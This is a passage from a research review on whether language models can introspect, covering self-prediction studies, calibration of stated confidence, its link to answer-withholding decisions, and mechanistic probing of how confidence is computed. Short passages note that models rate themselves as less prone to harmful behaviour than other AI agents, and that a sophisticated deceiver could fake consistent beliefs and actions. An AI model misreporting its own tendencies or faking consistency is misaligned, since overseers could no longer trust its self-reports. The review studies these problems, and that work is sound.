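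The best-known positive result comes from Binder and colleagues. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), Binder's group trained models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as a reply's second character. The models did better than other models trained on the same facts about them.

There are two main objections to reading this as introspection. The first, raised in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), is that a model could work out its reply internally and then read off the second character. An outsider still couldn't easily do this, but it would be of limited use for confidence, because working out that it would answer "1848" doesn't give the model an estimate of how likely 1848 is to be right.

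Song and colleagues raise the other objection, that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Model A's reports may therefore fit A's behaviour better than they fit B's because B is different, even if A has not introspected. The fair comparison is with a near-copy of A. If A has privileged access, its reports should fit its own behaviour better than they fit the near-copy's.

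They made this comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. One experiment used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. The researchers measured how much more probable each model found one sentence than the other, then asked it directly which was better English. Both methods usually gave the right answer, but their measures of how strong the preference was correlated only weakly, never above 0.25 even within a single model.

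More similar models predicted each other better, but a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. Song and colleagues found the same when models chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense text, where there was no correct answer for the models to agree on. These results suggest that models don't gain access to their own token probabilities merely by learning to produce text. A developer who expects a model's stated confidence to be the probability it gave its answer may therefore be wrong. The results don't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models were trained to predict themselves.

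Later experiments that trained models to predict themselves have also had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour or the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a more positive result without special training. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of one's own answer and recognising which of several similar prompts had produced a given reply. Models did significantly better at these tasks on their own outputs than other models did on those outputs (p = 0.021). But the comparison didn't control for similarity, so it is open to Song and colleagues' objection.

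In another of their tests, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. But asking a model to imagine careful deliberation may also make it consider the dilemma more carefully, which could explain the result without self-knowledge. A better test of self-knowledge would compare its predictions with another model's predictions about GPT-5.2, rather than with its own immediate answers.

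A test of models' explanations gives some further support for privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than the substitutes were, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. But all the substitutes came from different model families, so this test didn't include near-copies either.

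*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reasonably interprets the earlier results as showing that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others because they have access to their own learned concepts. On this reading, the advantage doesn't show that models are aware of how they process a question. If that advantage were large, it would still be enough for a model to forecast its own success.

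### Confidence that an outsider can read

Reasoning models write text before they answer, which gives an observer much more evidence. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used this text to study whether a model can read its confidence from a hidden belief or must first explore possible answers in writing. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 270 factual and mathematical questions.

When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence was barely informative, with an AUROC of 0.56. The researchers got an AUROC of 0.88 by sampling ten short answers and measuring how much they varied. The model's answers therefore contained information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence did not reflect.

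They then made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. This is evidence that the reasoning improved the confidence itself and didn't just make the questions easier.

Finally, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read DeepSeek's reasoning, listed the answers it mentioned, and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. A more even spread of probabilities counted as lower confidence. With the longest reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's scores had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

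Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and only summarises the alternatives it has written down. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The prompt told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and the sample transcript includes a remark that its confidence is high. The reader may have used such remarks, whatever produced them. The reader's scores and DeepSeek's were also about equally good at finding errors, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they weren't measuring exactly the same thing. Still, after long reasoning, an observer who could read the text gained little from also asking DeepSeek for a confidence score.

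### Reports about general tendencies

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict how they behave across many situations, rather than on a single question. They ran nine behavioural tests on twelve model setups from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One test, for example, checked whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. They measured how often each model showed the behaviour in different situations, such as different exam subjects, and asked it to predict those rates.

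To test whether the model's predictions were about itself in particular, the researchers also asked it the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
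| Model's report about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model's report about itself, after seeing the test items | 0.24 |
| Model's report about AI agents in general, after seeing the test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that asking about the model itself helped. In a further check, models' answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Frontier models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

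Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average when they had only a description. They also predicted higher exam scores for themselves. This bias would make a model's predictions of its own success too optimistic. Asking the model about a typical AI agent instead could partly avoid this.

The exam results are the most closely related to confidence, but they could reveal very little self-knowledge because only about 4% of the reliable variation in scores across subjects was specific to a model. The rest followed a pattern that the models shared, and other models' scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the target's. The failures on other behaviours, where models differed much more, are stronger evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

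Giving a model its own record helped, but no more than giving the record to another model. When models were given their measured rates in other situations, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model, reached 0.28 with the same information. In the treaty example, the auditor's tally might therefore be as useful to another model as to the one it describes.

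Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. They measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. All four models became much better at predicting this difference, but the training also changed it, by 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B and by 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B. A model that learns from its record may therefore end up partly describing its earlier self. Using a trained copy to make the forecasts while the original model keeps answering the questions avoids this problem, though the copy is then strictly an outside forecaster.

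In a version of Binder and colleagues' experiment, researchers trained models to predict features of their next reply. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its reports about general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers hypothesize that a feature of one reply is already present in the model's activity when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect it to an output. A rate over many situations would not be present in the same way. If so, this would help explain why P(IK), which concerns a single question, was fairly easy to train.

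### Useful forecasts without self-knowledge

The evidence for privileged self-knowledge is strongest for features of a single reply, though most of the positive results there lack a comparison with a near-copy of the model. Models have a small advantage in predicting their own correctness, and only on factual questions. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no advantage for general tendencies. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair for introspection as a whole but slightly generous for forecasts of success.

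A forecast can still be very useful without any self-knowledge, because models find many of the same questions hard. Suppose models A and B each get 70 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20, so they agree on 80, roughly the rate Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions. The probability that A is right is then 60/70, or 0.86, when B is right and 10/30, or 0.33, when B is wrong.

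A forecaster that used only these two numbers would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.76 for A's answers and a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for always stating 0.7. In practice, a forecaster can't tell whether B is right without knowing the answer, but it can learn which kinds of question models like B get right. Knowledge specific to A would help only with the remaining 20 questions.

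Xiao and colleagues trained a forecaster of this kind from a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, using the records of eight models. Its input was the question, the answer and the name of the model that gave the answer. They compared it with forecasters also trained from Qwen3-8B, but on only one model's record. For Llama3.1-8B, the shared forecaster had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the one trained on Llama's record alone. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. The other models' records evidently helped the forecaster predict these two models' mistakes.

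The shared forecaster also worked for Qwen3-32B, a model whose record it had never seen. Its calibration error was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for the model's own confidence, taken from token probabilities. The forecaster transferred less well to new sets of questions, but recalibrating it on 5% of a new set lowered its calibration error to the level of a forecaster trained on that set. Like the trivia-trained P(IK), it needed some record of the kind of task it was forecasting.

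A model's access to its own knowledge would be most valuable where such records are missing or misleading, for example when a new model has memorised unusual facts. It is also hardest to check whether the access is real in those cases. For ordinary questions, a user who reads confidence as self-prediction has little reason to care whether the forecast comes from the model or from an outsider with a better record. On the commitment reading, the outsider's number can't replace the model's own, however accurate it is, because it doesn't commit the model to anything.

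## Stated confidence compared with later decisions

If a stated confidence commits a model to anything, that should show in what the model does next, such as whether it keeps or withdraws its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence better predicts this choice or whether the answer is correct.

### The decision-truth gap

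In Kumaran's experiment, a model first answers a question. A separate request shows the model the question and its answer, and the model rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. A third request shows both again, and the model chooses between submitting the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The model gives its rating before any request mentions withholding answers, so the rating can't simply repeat a decision about whether to submit the answer.

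Kumaran compared stated confidence with calibrated token probability, which is the probability of the chosen option after a temperature adjustment that brings it as close as possible to the model's accuracy on separate questions. Four models answered without reasoning, on MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of the factual question set SimpleQA. Four reasoning models answered these two sets and two harder ones.

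The main measure is the decision-truth gap:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for the decision is the chance that a randomly chosen submitted answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one. Suppose a model submits two answers, at 0.9 and 0.8, and withholds two, at 0.6 and 0.5. Both submitted answers have higher confidence than both withheld ones, so this AUROC is 1. If the answers at 0.9 and 0.6 are right and the others wrong, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs. The AUROC for correctness is then 0.75, and the gap is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25.

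The table gives the gaps for the models that answered without reasoning, using the ten phrases.

| | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | +0.02 |
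| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The average gap for token probability, which Kumaran could measure in 23 combinations, was not reliably different from zero. The reasoning models had about the same gap in stated confidence as the other models.

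Stated confidence was also rather poor at identifying errors. In the models that didn't reason, the ten phrases had an AUROC for correctness of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. The decisions weren't very accurate either. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers, but also 65% of its right ones.

The third request warned that some questions had no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", which may have encouraged this caution. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%. The median gap for the ten phrases was +0.16 without the warning and +0.13 with it, so the warning doesn't explain the gaps.

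### The threshold objection

A gap can appear even if stated confidence carries information only about whether an answer is correct. The calibrated model in the earlier example states 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.5 on the other half, and its AUROC for correctness is 0.74. If it submits every answer at 0.9 and withholds every answer at 0.5, its AUROC for the decision is 1 and its gap is +0.26. This equals the largest gap in the table, even though the model's policy would be the best one in a quiz that deducts 4 points for a wrong answer.

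Kumaran raises the objection that the gap arises because the model's confidence fully determines its decision, whereas correctness also depends on things the model doesn't know. Kumaran responds by removing what stated confidence shares with token probability.

Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability. If the line predicts 0.7 for an answer and the model states 0.9, the remainder is +0.2. Kumaran treats token probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer, so subtracting the prediction should remove most of the information in stated confidence about whether the answer is correct. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder is noise and should predict neither correctness nor the decision. If stated confidence also includes a readiness to commit, the remainder should still predict the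 decision.

When Kumaran removed token probability from stated confidence, the remainder had a median AUROC for the ten phrases of 0.64 for withholding and 0.49, about chance, for correctness. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder predicted both, at 0.63 for withholding and 0.69 for correctness. Kumaran concludes that a component of stated confidence reflects commitment to the answer rather than its truth.

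There is a problem with this argument, because noise can affect decisions too. Suppose a model estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and its estimate is randomly 0.15 too high or too low. It states the estimate as its confidence and submits the answer if the estimate is above 0.7. In this invented example, the four cases are equally common:

| Chance of being right | Error | Stated confidence | Decision |
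|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.15 | 0.95 | Submit |
| 0.8 | −0.15 | 0.65 | Withhold |
| 0.6 | +0.15 | 0.75 | Submit |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.45 | Withhold |

This model's stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of its true chance of being right. But subtracting that true chance leaves +0.15 for every submitted answer and −0.15 for every withheld one. This remainder predicts the decision perfectly but doesn't predict correctness, which is the pattern that Kumaran attributes to readiness to commit. Stated confidence is also much higher for submitted answers than for withheld ones in this example, although the true chance of being right is no higher.

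Kumaran's prediction would hold if the errors arose only when the model wrote down its rating. But a model that finds a wrong option plausible when it rates the answer will probably find it plausible again when it decides whether to submit the answer. The remainder shows that stated confidence and the later decision share something that token probability lacks, and that this shared part is of little use for identifying right answers. It might be a readiness to commit, or a mistaken estimate of truth that the model acts on. The second possibility would still be closer to the commitment reading, because the model would have taken a stance on the question, though a badly founded one.

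The figure of 0.49 for correctness is probably also too low. Models use only a few of the available ratings, so many answers have the same stated confidence. Among those, the subtraction gives the highest remainder to the answer with the lowest token probability, which is most likely to be wrong. In an extreme case, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100. The remainder there had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.79, so reversing its ranking would give almost exactly the same result as the remainder. Kumaran takes the below-chance results for some other combinations as further evidence against the truth-only account, but milder versions of the same effect could explain them.

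Kumaran's regressions, which predict correctness from the two forms of stated confidence and token probability together, avoid this problem and give a similar result. Token probability alone accounted for 42 to 87% of the explained variation, and the stated ratings typically added about 2%. For withholding, the more useful of the two ratings alone accounted for 16 to 64% of the explained variation. So in these four models, stated confidence probably adds little information about whether an answer is correct beyond what token probability provides.

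The reply is much weaker for reasoning models, because token probability is a poor measure of doubt after a model has reasoned to an answer. Kumaran therefore interrupted most of the reasoning at the 95% point to read the probabilities, but they were still a poor guide. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations that Kumaran could compare. After controlling for token probability and correctness, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict withholding. That isn't surprising if token probability contained little of the model's evidence.

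### Reading and changing the decision inside the model

Kumaran also tested whether the later decision could be predicted from Gemma 4's internal activity at the token immediately after its answer, a position that earlier work had linked to stated confidence. This token comes before the request to submit or withhold the answer. A probe trained to predict the decision still had an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict correctness reached 0.66. In Gemma 3, the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, Gemma 4's figures were only 0.68 and 0.53.

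The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less striking than it looks. Gemma 4 makes the decision itself, and at the temperature of zero that Kumaran used, the same input should lead to the same decision, so the model's activity probably contains most of what determines it. Correctness depends on facts about the world, and a probe can't extract knowledge that the model lacks.

The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. The cosine similarity between their directions was −0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. Along the decision direction, Gemma 4's answers formed two separate clusters, with 84% in one and 16% in the other, close to the shares it submitted and withheld. Kumaran takes this as a sign that the model had nearly reached a yes-or-no decision before anyone asked for one. However, the method may exaggerate how clear the clusters are, because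 it projects all 2,000 answers onto the probe's direction, and a probe with thousands of inputs can often separate the answers it was trained on almost perfectly.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran used steering, adding a chosen pattern to the model's activity while it ran. The pattern was the difference between Gemma 4's average activity on the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and its average on the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran removed the part that overlapped with a similar pattern for token probability, then added the rest when the model was about to decide.

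Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it withhold more of its 200 test answers. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because it withheld only about 15% of its answers to begin with. The pattern specific to token probability also changed its decisions. Kumaran ran this test only on Gemma 4, because in Gemma 3 the patterns for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

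An earlier steering experiment, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had a much larger effect on Gemma 3. The model withheld 66.5% of its answers at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. But the steering pattern came from the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the result is good evidence that an internal confidence signal affects withholding, but weaker evidence about stated confidence.

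Together, the steering results suggest that stated confidence and the decision have a common cause inside the model. The model couldn't see its earlier rating when it decided, so the results don't show that the rating itself influences the decision, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does.

### One belief behind many decisions

If one internal state underlies both what a model says and what it does, an observer should be able to infer that state from some responses and use it to predict others. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests this with questions about the world rather than about the model's own answers. It covers three domains with 500 cases each: patients who may have kidney disease, players who may be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and survey experiments where one condition may produce a higher average than the other.

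Nine models responded to 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked for a probability, as a number, a phrase or a range. The other 13 asked for decisions, and 12 of those came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt tells the model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10%. Another tells it that missing a case costs nine times as much as screening a healthy patient. A third offers a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the average gain from the bet is:

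9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

This is positive when p is above 0.1. A model that has a single belief about the patient and maximizes its average payoff should therefore make the same choice in all three versions.

The researchers assumed that each case had one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For each decision prompt, they estimated two constants, a and b:

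log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

The constant b had to be positive, so a higher belief always made "yes" more likely. For a new case, z could then be inferred from some of the model's responses and used to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different responses in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

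A single stated probability was nearly as useful for predicting a model's behaviour as all the other responses together. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the other responses' improvement over guessing. If the other responses together put 90% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, the stated probability alone would get more than 86%.

However, a stated number can predict a model's decision even if the model doesn't treat that number as a probability. The weaker models often acted at a different threshold from the one in their instructions, and many had a higher threshold when the choice was presented as a bet. An observer who knew these patterns could still predict their decisions, because "yes" was always more likely with a stated 0.3 than with a stated 0.2. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, came close to the instructed thresholds regardless of how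 the choice was presented.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found a similar mismatch when GPT-4o was told to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. Raising the threshold made the model withhold answers more often. But when its token probability for an answer was 80%, it was as likely to withhold as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, well below the 80% expected if it had applied the threshold to that probability.

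A model's belief can also change as it reasons. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had two models reason about the same case several times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), models choosing among four moves switched their preferred move six times on average before settling. So a stated probability may predict a decision in the same conversation better than one in a separate conversation.

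### Information that the stated number leaves out

The February 2026 paper *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* examines whether a model's stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses when it acts. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease and diagnoses 100 of them with it. If 40 of those 100 and 20 of the others have the disease, the stated probability is calibrated, because 60 of the 200 are ill. But the diagnosed patients are twice as likely to be ill as the others, so the model evidently used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its stated probability.

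The test checks whether the decision gives any information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. If the stated probability is the belief the agent acts on, the decision can't add any, even if we don't know what the agent wants or its choices are partly random.

The researchers used four medical tasks and four model set-ups: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. Each model gave its probability in one conversation and its decision in another, where it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of task and model failed the test. Correcting the probabilities for miscalibration didn't help.

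For the stronger models, the decision usually added little information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. Knowing both reduced the error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15% for Llama, but by 5 to 6% for the others, and of those smaller averages only the one for GPT-5 with high reasoning was clearly above zero. The reduction was largest on the heart disease task, where it averaged 16% across the four models.

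Some of this may be random variation rather than information the model failed to report. If a model's belief about a patient differs between two conversations, the probability from one is only a noisy measure of the belief behind the decision in the other. The decision could then help predict the outcome even if the model acted on exactly what it believed each time. A related test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives some support to this explanation. The test used a belief inferred from all 16 responses, which averages out some of the noise, and found very little leftover information in the decisions of the most capable models tested.

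A second condition in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* is that a higher stated probability should move a model towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it. The researchers note that an agent could meet both conditions without holding the stated belief, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could choose its numbers and actions to fit each other.

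### Predicting action well and truth poorly

Kumaran describes stated confidence as mainly a sign of commitment, while *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats stated probabilities as good measures of belief. These conclusions can both hold, because a model can act consistently on bad beliefs. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence in 500 answers and submits them all, though only 300 are right. It states 0.5 for another 500 and withholds them all, though 250 are right. Its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55. It may still be an accurate measure of what the model believes.

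The leftover information in the medical decisions doesn't contradict this either, since it shows that some information about truth can affect a decision without affecting the stated number. Kumaran's regressions also suggest this. Token probability typically accounted for 11% of the explained variation in withholding, a share that the stated ratings did not account for. A decision to withhold can therefore depend both on evidence that the stated confidence doesn't reflect and on a part of the stated confidence that has little to do with truth.

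Findings differ on whether one number is enough to describe a model's state. In Kumaran's data, stated confidence and token probability both helped to predict decisions, whereas *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that a second hidden number added nothing. But all the prompts in that study were about outside events, so they were unlikely to reveal a separate tendency for models to stand by their own answers, if one exists.

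Differences in capability may also matter. The models whose behaviour best fitted a single belief were newer than most of those Kumaran tested, and Gemma 3 27B is the only model in both studies. A useful next step would be to calculate the decision-truth gap for GPT-5.6 Terra, since the researchers already have its stated probabilities, decisions and the true outcomes.

### Why readiness to commit is not enough

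The commitment reading requires much more than a link between stated confidence and the choice to submit an answer. Kumaran's models made that choice without knowing how bad a wrong answer would be, so no particular threshold was correct. If a model always used a confidence threshold of 0.6, its stated confidence would predict its decisions with a perfect AUROC. But the model would also submit an answer at 0.7 when a mistake would be disastrous, which would be a serious failure on the commitment reading.

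Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the cost of mistakes. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and withholding earned nothing. By the same reasoning as in the quiz, a model with a stated confidence of c should answer only if:

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

For a penalty of 4, the threshold is the familiar 0.8. For a penalty of 100, it is 0.99.

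The models answered almost everything at every penalty, including on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference. On that exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, and only 26% of its decisions followed the rule. It scored −0.54 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, where withholding every answer would score 0. It would have scored −0.09 if it had always followed the rule.

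Agreement with the rule isn't always a good sign, because a model that states 100% confidence for everything can answer everything without breaking the rule. Wang and colleagues tested older models than GPT-5.6 Terra, which mostly followed the payoffs in its instructions. Barkan and colleagues found that models acted fairly consistently on their forecasts when choosing coding contracts. But the stakes were one dollar throughout, so that experiment couldn't show whether a higher penalty would make the models more careful.

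Stated confidence also hardly changed as the penalty rose, which Wang and colleagues describe as a lack of awareness of costs. This criticism seems mistaken, because a penalty is not evidence about the question and doesn't change how often the model's answers are right. On both readings, confidence should stay the same and only the decision should change.

To find out what Kumaran's remainder consists of, an experimenter could tell a model the penalty before asking for its confidence. If stated confidence expresses a readiness to submit the answer, it should fall as the penalty rises and the model becomes more cautious. If it is an estimate of truth, even a poor one, it should stay the same while the model withholds more answers. Wang and colleagues' results can't settle this because the models they tested didn't become more cautious, so the experiment needs a model that does respond to penalties.

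A commitment must also be consistent with the model's other commitments. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a share price rising and 0.5 to it not rising. If the model bets at those odds, someone can sell it one ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the price rises, and another for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, whatever happens. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

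Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of various events in stock returns data and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those odds. They found substantial incoherence, especially when the events had many logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the context could increase the incoherence tenfold. Their method doesn't require the actual outcomes, so it can show that a model's commitments are incoherent before any forecast can be checked.

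*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* also checked whether models' probabilities for patients agreed with the weighted average of their probabilities for subgroups of those patients. Models that did well on the tests of belief and action did not necessarily do well on this one. A model could also pass Kumaran's test and fail this one, because submitting one answer at a time doesn't require its probabilities to be consistent with each other, and the reverse is possible too.

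## How models compute the confidence they state

Researchers can also look for the source of a stated confidence inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 62 layers and a list of 5,376 numbers for each token. Attention, one part of each layer, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse. Experimenters can record an open-weight model's activations and change them while the model runs.

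### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at one token:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit labelled examples, such as 1,000 answers marked right or wrong. If the score also separates right from wrong answers to new questions, the activations contain information about correctness. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may rely on something correlated with correctness, such as how famous the question's subject is.

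Steering, as in the experiments on withholding answers, changes a model's activations from h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α is the strength. If this raises the stated confidence, the direction can influence that number, though the model may not normally use it to compute confidence.

The best direction for a probe is usually not the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Suppose two activations are both higher by 1 on average for true statements, but the second has four times the variance for unrelated reasons. The best probe gives them weights of 1 and 0.25 because the second is noisier. A common choice for steering is the difference between the averages for true and false statements, which weights the two activations equally, and steering tends to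 work better close to that direction.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Researchers typically corrupt the input until a behaviour disappears, then restore the original activations at a single token and layer. If the behaviour returns, those activations are sufficient to produce it. Ablation replaces one token's activations with an average in an otherwise normal run. If the behaviour gets worse, those activations were necessary. If it doesn't, the model may have the same information elsewhere.

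Attention blocking stops one token from attending to another. If the output changes, this shows that information normally passes directly between those tokens. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the information may have passed through other tokens or moved in an earlier layer.

### Computed on request or stored with the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used all these methods to test whether a model evaluates its answer only when asked for a confidence, or evaluates it automatically, stores the result and looks it up when asked.

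In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B read a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer with one of ten phrases. The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so any confidence signal in the activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

Steering at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the final colon changed it most in layers 30 to 35. This is consistent with the signal moving from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

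In the patching experiment, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activations recovered none.

To test whether the line break matters only because it holds the content of the answer, the researchers copied its activations from one question to another. Activations from a high-confidence answer raised the rating of a low-confidence one, and the reverse swap lowered the rating of a high-confidence one. Swaps between answers with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that copying from any other answer would cause. The question and answer receiving the activations stayed the same, so the copied activations must have carried something about confidence that applies across questions. This could be a general sense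 that a subject is familiar rather than a finished judgement, since both would carry over in the same way.

The researchers then used attention blocking to trace how information flows, with a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect in earlier layers. So information flows from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

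This is good evidence that Gemma stores a confidence signal, but weaker evidence that most of its stated confidence comes from that signal. With the longer prompt, preventing every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break could read it. Some tokens after the request may therefore have evaluated the answer afresh. The researchers regard storage as the main route, but not the only one.

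They found similar results for Gemma on maths problems and MMLU exam questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia, where steering had a weaker effect. Patching and swapping also worked in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, but ablating its line break had no effect, probably because its written reasoning held the same information.

The stored signal also included much more than token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and ablation at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first word, didn't affect the rating.

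The researchers take this as a sign that the model evaluates its answer more richly. The evaluation is separate but not evidently better, since stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability. Part of the extra variation in stated confidence may reflect bias or the model's readiness to submit an answer, which Kumaran later predicted from activations at the same position.

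### One direction for accuracy and another for the stated number

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why stated confidence is often so far from accuracy. They asked Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence before attempting a problem, so the number is a self-prediction. Predicting success may be harder than rating a finished answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence usually predicts correctness somewhat better after the answer than before it, especially in maths.

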